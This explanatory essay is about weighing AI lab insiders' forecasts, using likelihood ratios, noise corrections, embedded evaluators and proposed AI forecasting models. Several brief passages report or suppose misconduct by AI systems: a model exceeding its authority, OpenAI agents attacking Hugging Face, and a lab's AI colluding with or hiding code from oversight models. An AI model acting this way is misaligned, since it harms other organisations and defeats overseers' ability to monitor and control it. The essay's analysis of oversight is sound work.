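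Naam's follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google. It reports that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's public trend implied. These figures deserve some extra weight because they make OpenAI look slower, and a company seeking investment would not ordinarily want that.

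They don't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, which explicitly concerns well-specified tasks. Naam argues that real work is messier. He also had little or no Anthropic data, because the company hasn't released anything as detailed as OpenAI has. Both findings could be correct if models are improving very quickly on tasks with clear instructions and much more slowly on other tasks.

### Does hype explain it?

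METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" how much AI has accelerated its research, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. If insiders' claims of rapid progress were only hype, as critics often say, Anthropic's public report should have exaggerated the speed-up.

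Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a higher number would have helped it raise money. Regulation and liability may have given it a reason to report a lower one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said these models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company close to such a threshold has a reason to report a low figure. Anthropic may also just have been cautious about an uncertain estimate.

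Amodei's essay is also hard to reconcile with the hype theory, because telling investors that your product may become uncontrollable would not normally help sell shares. Critics usually reply that a warning can also serve the company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was ahead in it and was preparing a share offering in which it boasted of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that applied to everyone could preserve its lead. Quartz read an earlier warning by Amodei partly as a "positioning statement", and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

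A leaked draft bill gives this reply some support. Anthropic had been taking the draft to members of Congress, and thezvi, in *AI #191*, describes it as similar to another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. A company that wanted rules it could easily live with would ask for regulation and promote a mild version, but so might a sincerely worried company that thought only a mild bill could pass.

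Sam Altman and Elon Musk both supported Amodei's call, which they would have been less likely to do if it only protected a rival. But their support required little of them. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the full plan.

If a critic attributes labs' boasts to fundraising and their warnings to marketing, no statement by a lab could count against the critic's theory. If the critic is right and Anthropic would have issued the same warning whatever the facts, the likelihood ratio is 1, and outsiders should keep whatever view they had before rather than conclude that the danger is small. Financial motives weaken a statement as evidence, but they are not evidence that it is false.

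### Acts that cost something

Some insiders back up their claims by giving up money or time. The size of the sacrifice matters less as evidence than how often people would make it if the claim were false.

OpenAI gave up a planned launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A company would hardly invent a story about its own model exceeding its authority, so the decision is good evidence that the tests went badly. It is weaker evidence of how badly they went, because OpenAI may not have given up much. According to thezvi's *AI #188*, it instead released GPT-6.1 Sol, a much cheaper model that it pitched as approaching Astra's quality. After the attack on Hugging Face, another incident could also have harmed the company more than a delay would, so it might have shelved a model with fairly minor faults.

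A training pause is harder to interpret because outsiders can't see whether training has stopped, and a lab short of computing power can use the idle chips to serve customers. OpenAI's two-week pause also came after its agents had attacked another company, so it would have been under pressure to do something even if its managers thought the risk was small. If managers would pause 80% of the time when they were seriously worried about the next model and 40% of the time when they only wanted to repair the company's reputation, the likelihood ratio would be 2, no better than the employee's hint.

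People can give up a great deal by resigning. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. According to NDTV, he left before his equity vested, when the company was about two months from what could be the largest initial public offering ever. Someone in his position probably believes what he says. But a person may also resign because he already has enough money, has fallen out with colleagues, or expects a better career as a campaigner. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions the possibility of an orchestrated campaign but doesn't claim there was one.

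A sincere resignation shows only what the person believes. Employees who wrongly think a disaster is coming will give up their shares just as readily as those who are right. The earlier example put the chance of a costly act at 3% if the claim was false. If sincere but mistaken employees raise that to 12%, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2.5, and the 20% prior rises to only 38%.

The number of people who could have resigned also matters. Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees, each with a 0.1% chance of resigning in protest over a year if there is no special danger and a 0.5% chance if there is. At least one protest resignation is 95% likely without the danger and almost certain with it, so news that someone has resigned barely changes the odds that the danger exists. The number of resignations is far more informative, because the expected number is 3 without the danger and 15 with it.

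### Why secrets sound more convincing

Outsiders may give insiders' hints too much weight just because the information behind them is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on US foreign policy. In the first, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the second, people rated the quality of documents supposedly from the State Department and the National Security Council more highly when the documents were secret.

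The researchers described one of the experiments in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, published in The New York Times. Participants read two real policy papers from 1995, written by two government bodies, about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. Both papers had since become public under the Freedom of Information Act, so the researchers could present real documents as either secret or public. People rated the same information as more accurate and reliable when it was labeled secret, and thought decisions based on it were wiser.

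The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it can't show how much outsiders should correct for them. The experiments were also about governments, and people may be more suspicious of secrets held by a company that has shares to sell.

The habit of giving secret information more weight is partly reasonable. One reason the researchers give for it, according to Sources and Methods (2013), is that secret information sometimes is better, particularly where opponents are trying to outwit each other. An unreleased benchmark score is better evidence about the next model than anything public. But outsiders who hear a hint don't see the score itself, and the secrecy that makes the score valuable also prevents them from checking whether the hint is accurate.

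Anonymous hints can also persuade people. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), which analyses two survey experiments on nationally representative samples, argues that remarks by unnamed officials can increase public support for military action because people infer that the policy is succeeding. Anonymous lab employees who describe powerful unreleased models could have a similar effect, though nobody appears to have tested this. An outsider whose estimate of the likelihood ratio already accounts for an employee's access should not give the statement extra weight for being secret, since that would count the same advantage twice.

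## How outsiders can weight and check insider forecasts

An outsider is right to adopt a lab employee's probability if the employee knows everything the outsider knows and more, reports honestly, and makes no errors of judgment. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) begins with a similar case, in which a person with no information of their own adopts any forecaster's probability unchanged.

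The argument is short. Let *I* be everything the insider knows about an event *A*, and let *O* be what the outsider knows, all of which is also part of *I*. The insider reports *p* = *P*(*A* | *I*). Then

$$P(A\mid O,p) = E\big[P(A\mid I)\mid O,p\big] = p$$

The outsider's own facts make no difference, because the insider has already allowed for them.

An OpenAI employee's forecast of an OpenAI launch next week may come close to meeting all of these conditions, but most insider forecasts that governments and investors care about fail at least one.

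### What the insider may not know

Insiders often lack facts that outsiders have, especially about rival labs and outside research.

Satopää and colleagues use a coin example to show why it matters whether forecasters have the same information. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and flips it, and it lands heads. Anyone who sees this should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If an insider and an outsider saw the same flip, their combined estimate should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips of the same coin, and both were heads, it should be 4/5. They each report 2/3 in either case, so no one can tell from the reports alone which combined estimate is right.

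An outsider needs to know what evidence the insider considered. Suppose an academic has found so many errors in a benchmark's answer key that no model is likely to score above 85%, and a lab employee predicts 90%. The academic should ask whether the employee knows about the errors. If not, deferring to the employee would mean ignoring the best evidence either of them has.

### How to read a noisy 90%

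Outsiders can weigh self-interested statements with a likelihood ratio, as they can with hints and boasts, by comparing how likely the insider would be to make the statement if it were true and if it were false. An honest insider can still have poor judgment, which outsiders can use the BIN (bias, information, noise) model to correct for.

The hypothetical insider from the earlier example had more information than the outsider (*γ* = 0.5 against 0.3) but much more noise (*δ* = 1 against 0.1). Suppose that neither is biased, that half of the events they forecast happen, and that each reports a probability of 90%.

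The first step is to recover *Z*, the forecaster's private total of the evidence. The model says that *p* = Φ(*Z*/√(1−*γ*)), and Φ turns 1.28 into 90%, so the insider's *Z* is 1.28 × √0.5, or 0.91. The next step is to shrink *Z*, because part of it is noise. The best estimate of *Z*\*, the true total that decides the event, is *Zγ*/(*γ*+*δ*). For the insider, that is a third of 0.91, or 0.30. *Z*\* remains uncertain, with a variance of 1 − *γ*²/(*γ*+*δ*). The corrected probability is the chance that *Z*\* is above zero:

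$$P(A\mid Z) = \Phi\left(\frac{Z\,\gamma/(\gamma+\delta)}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2/(\gamma+\delta)}}\right)$$

| | Noisy insider | Disciplined outsider |
|---|---|---|
| *Z* behind a reported 90% | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| Share of *Z* to keep | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Best estimate of *Z*\* | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Remaining standard deviation | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Corrected probability | 63% | 82% |

Although the insider knows more, a 90% forecast from the insider deserves less trust than one from the outsider, almost entirely because the insider's forecasts are noisier. If the insider were as disciplined as the outsider (*δ* = 0.1), the insider's 90% would imply a probability of 84%, barely more than the outsider's 82%. Extra information mainly lets a forecaster reach figures like 90% or 10% more often, and has little effect on how far to trust those figures.

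The base rate also matters. Insiders often make news by predicting something unusual. If only a fifth of such events happen, the noisy insider's 90% forecast implies a probability of about 39%, which is nearly double the base rate, but the event is still more likely not to happen. Bias lowers the probability too. At the original 50% base rate, the noisy insider's 90% forecast would imply 58% instead of 63% if the insider also overestimated change as much as the tournament's untrained volunteers (*μ* = 0.36).

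This correction suits forecasts that an insider has pieced together from several partial clues, which probably include most forecasts about the next few years. But a 90% forecast from an employee who has seen a signed launch order needs little or no discount. Nobody can do the calculation properly for a real lab employee, because estimating noise takes a long record of scored forecasts.

### Several insiders

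Suppose an outsider gives a 20% chance that a lab has made a breakthrough, and two employees each post a hint with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the hints are independent, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%. If both employees are repeating what one colleague told them, the second hint adds nothing and the probability is only 33%. With five hints, the probability is 89% if they are independent but still 33% if they all repeat the same colleague, so an outsider who treats repeated hints as independent can end up badly overconfident.

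The same problem affects averages. If ten insiders as noisy as the one in the table had the same information but made unrelated mistakes, averaging their forecasts on the *Z* scale would cut the noise from 1 to 0.1, and a combined forecast of 90% would correspond to a probability of 84%. If one false rumour had misled all ten, the average would be no better than a single forecast, and 90% would still correspond to 63%.

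Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improved forecasts in the IARPA tournament almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging therefore can't be expected to remove a bias that everyone shares, such as the optimism of people who joined a lab because they expected fast progress.

Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gains in informal Slack polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them. Polling more employees would not have fixed the lack of effort.

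Averaging has another weakness when insiders know different things. Suppose public evidence suggests that a lab's next model will score 60 on some test. Two employees have both seen a training log that adds 3 points to the forecast. One has also seen an experiment that adds 4 points, and the other a separate result that adds 2. They forecast 67 and 65, which average to 66, but someone who had seen all three pieces of evidence would forecast 69.

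- The average of the two forecasts is 66. It gives the shared log its full 3 points but halves the points from each private result.
- Adding both employees' adjustments to the public figure gives 72, because this counts the shared log twice.

Satopää (2017) proves in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* that an average of forecasts always underweights private information. He also shows that an average gives fully shared information the right weight, so it isn't quite accurate to blame the poor performance of averages on double counting, as researchers have sometimes done.

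Someone who sees only the two forecasts can't separate the log from the private results. The best compromise is to overweight the shared evidence so that less of the private evidence is lost. If all three pieces are equally informative on average, each employee's adjustment should get a weight of two-thirds, which gives a combined forecast of 68. This is higher than either forecast, so no ordinary average could produce it. Extremizing helped the tournament's crowd forecasts for the same reason.

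How far to go beyond the average of insiders' forecasts depends on how much evidence the insiders share. Two colleagues who read the same internal memo share most of their evidence, so averaging their forecasts loses little. An OpenAI employee and a Google employee who both expect a rapid advance probably have separate evidence, and together they justify more confidence than either has alone. Asking each of them what they have seen is better still, if they are free to answer.

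### A procedure

These points suggest five steps for an outsider who hears an insider's claim:

1. Name the private information someone would need to make the claim well, and ask whether this speaker is likely to have it.
2. Ask whether information of that kind is useful at this horizon.
3. Discount for the speaker's incentives and likely noise.
4. Count the separate sources of evidence, however many people repeat them.
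5. Ask for a dated forecast that outsiders can score.

In 2026 OpenAI said it was "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028, as The Indian Express reported in November. The system is meant to advance both deep learning and alignment. OpenAI knows how often its unreleased agents finish research projects without help, how quickly that rate is rising, and how much computing power it has ordered, all of which would help in judging the system's prospects.

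In November, the deadline for OpenAI's 2028 system was about 16 months away. Launch dates and current test scores are of little use for forecasting that far ahead, while trends in research automation and chip orders could still be quite useful. But OpenAI's staff can't have tested the system, and the methods for building it may not exist yet.

OpenAI's phrase "strong progress" is weak evidence, because the company is raising money and recruiting and would probably describe its progress this way in most circumstances. Suppose it would say so 95% of the time if it were going to meet its target and 75% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, and an outsider who had put the chance of success at 25% should raise it to about 30%.

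Hearing the claim from more OpenAI executives would add little evidence, because they would be relying on the same internal results. METR's assessment of Anthropic counts as a second source because it used another lab's data. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its understanding changed several times during the work. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting people. If these findings were 1.5 times as likely in a world where OpenAI meets its target as in one where it doesn't, the 30% estimate would rise to 39%.

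thezvi also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data to something near full automation of its research by the end of 2027. This looks like a third source, but it draws on the same company's records as METR did, so it should move the estimate much less.

Outsiders can't score OpenAI's target because, although it has a date, the company hasn't given a probability and could decide for itself what counts as an AI researcher, as it did with the research intern. According to the economist Jason Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), a usable forecast has to specify an outcome with a threshold, a deadline, a geographical scope, any conditions, and the part the model has to play. OpenAI could, for example, give the probability that by 31 March 2028 one of its systems will complete five out of ten research projects chosen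 by outsiders, without human help, to the satisfaction of named reviewers. If the probability were commercially sensitive, the company could give it to an evaluator to publish after the deadline.

### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders can also place evaluators inside a lab. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would get "employee-like access". Outside testers had often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

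Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. That is close to a briefing test, though in practice the evaluators' terms differ a lot.

| Evaluator and lab | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
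| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, data and employees | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

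METR has the widest access of the four, but it can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, which it pays directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

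On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and that Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

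Assessors are most restricted in talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

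These limits matter for forecasting because ordinary employees can know things that management doesn't, as the Glassdoor study found. An evaluator who talks only to people chosen by the company may learn roughly what its executives already believe. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

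The right to report refusals and redactions is valuable because it lets outsiders know that a lab, which might otherwise seem to have nothing to say, has blocked an evaluator's evidence. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because the data could be unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, though it can still cite security or intellectual property. An outsider who knows only that evidence is missing can't easily tell why the lab withheld it.

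METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed gives some idea of what evaluators can add. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the work began well before the September pledge and was separate from it. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the public version includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

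The assessment tested a specific claim by insiders. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set itself a threshold, which it reaches when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models already had. Readers of Anthropic's public report had no comparable way to check the claim.

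METR's estimate of the speed-up was higher than the one in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer internal models. Transluce won't be able to publish similar findings about OpenAI because its agreement doesn't allow it to publish results on internal-only models. It will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could therefore learn unpublished information about those models.

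An evaluator's conclusion usually deserves more weight than the lab's own. The evaluator has seen much of the private evidence, knows the outside research, and has less to gain from the lab's high valuation. But labs choose their evaluators and limit what those evaluators see. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that even METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

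Little from OpenAI's programme could have reached the public by December 2026. Transluce's six weeks of work were due to start early that month, and Apollo had not said when its four months would begin. The assessments OpenAI described cover how models behave and whether its safeguards work, so they would check claims about the present. Evaluators could make them more useful to forecasters by adding a few probabilities, such as the chance that a problem they found will appear again in the next model.

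### Reports under SB 53

California's SB 53 requires quarterly reports to state officials on internally used models. Outsiders learn what is in a report only if the state or the company releases it.

Buck Shlegeris considers this weak transparency compared with the radical openness Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed. He thinks intermediate requirements would give him some of the private information he wants. SB 53's mandate already existed when he wrote in spring 2026, so labs have probably filed more than one report since, but it is unclear how much the reports contain or what officials have done with them.

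A lab writes its own report, and an official without access to its systems can't easily tell what is missing. Reporting on a regular schedule still helps, because a lab has to report even when the news is bad. If the state asked each lab to include a few probabilities about the next three months, officials would soon have a record to score, and they could publish the scores without revealing the confidential information behind the forecasts.

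### Forecasts by AI models with inside information

In June 2026, Abaluck proposed giving the private information to AI models. A government agency or contractor would build several forecasting models with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier lab. Each model would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the lab carried on as planned. High probabilities would trigger a pause in frontier development, and work could resume once the forecasts had fallen for a fixed period.

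The models would run in secure environments with no outgoing network connection. Labs would not learn which models the agency was using, which should make it harder for a lab's own AI to collude with them. Only the probabilities and sealed explanations for regulators would be released. Abaluck describes a dashboard of risks but doesn't say whether the public would see it.

He doesn't assume the models are good enough yet. On ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, the best language models had become about as accurate as the median member of the public but were worse than superforecasters. He would therefore supplement them with less frequent forecasts by superforecasters. Before relying on the models, he would test whether inside information lets them beat public forecasts of release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and company valuations after a launch. As of June,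 these tests had not been done.

Abaluck describes a competition between a model with inside information and people and markets without it. This would come close to the missing comparison between insiders and outsiders, but the model could win because of its access or its own skill. Running the same model again without the lab's files would separate the two at little extra cost.

Labs might hide things from the forecasting models, so Abaluck proposes audits and penalties up to criminal liability. He thinks it would be harder to stop a lab's AI systems from hiding code, and doubts anyone could prevent it entirely.

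The models' success at forecasting release dates would also be limited evidence that they can forecast disasters, just as an insider's good record on launches is weak evidence about their ten-year forecasts. The trigger makes the disaster forecasts even harder to score. They estimate what will happen if a lab goes ahead, so if a high forecast leads to a pause, nobody finds out whether it was right. Most of the forecasts that could be scored would then be ones that put the danger low. Regulators could learn whether a 1% forecast was about right, but they would have little evidence about the accuracy of the 20% forecasts that stopped a lab's work.
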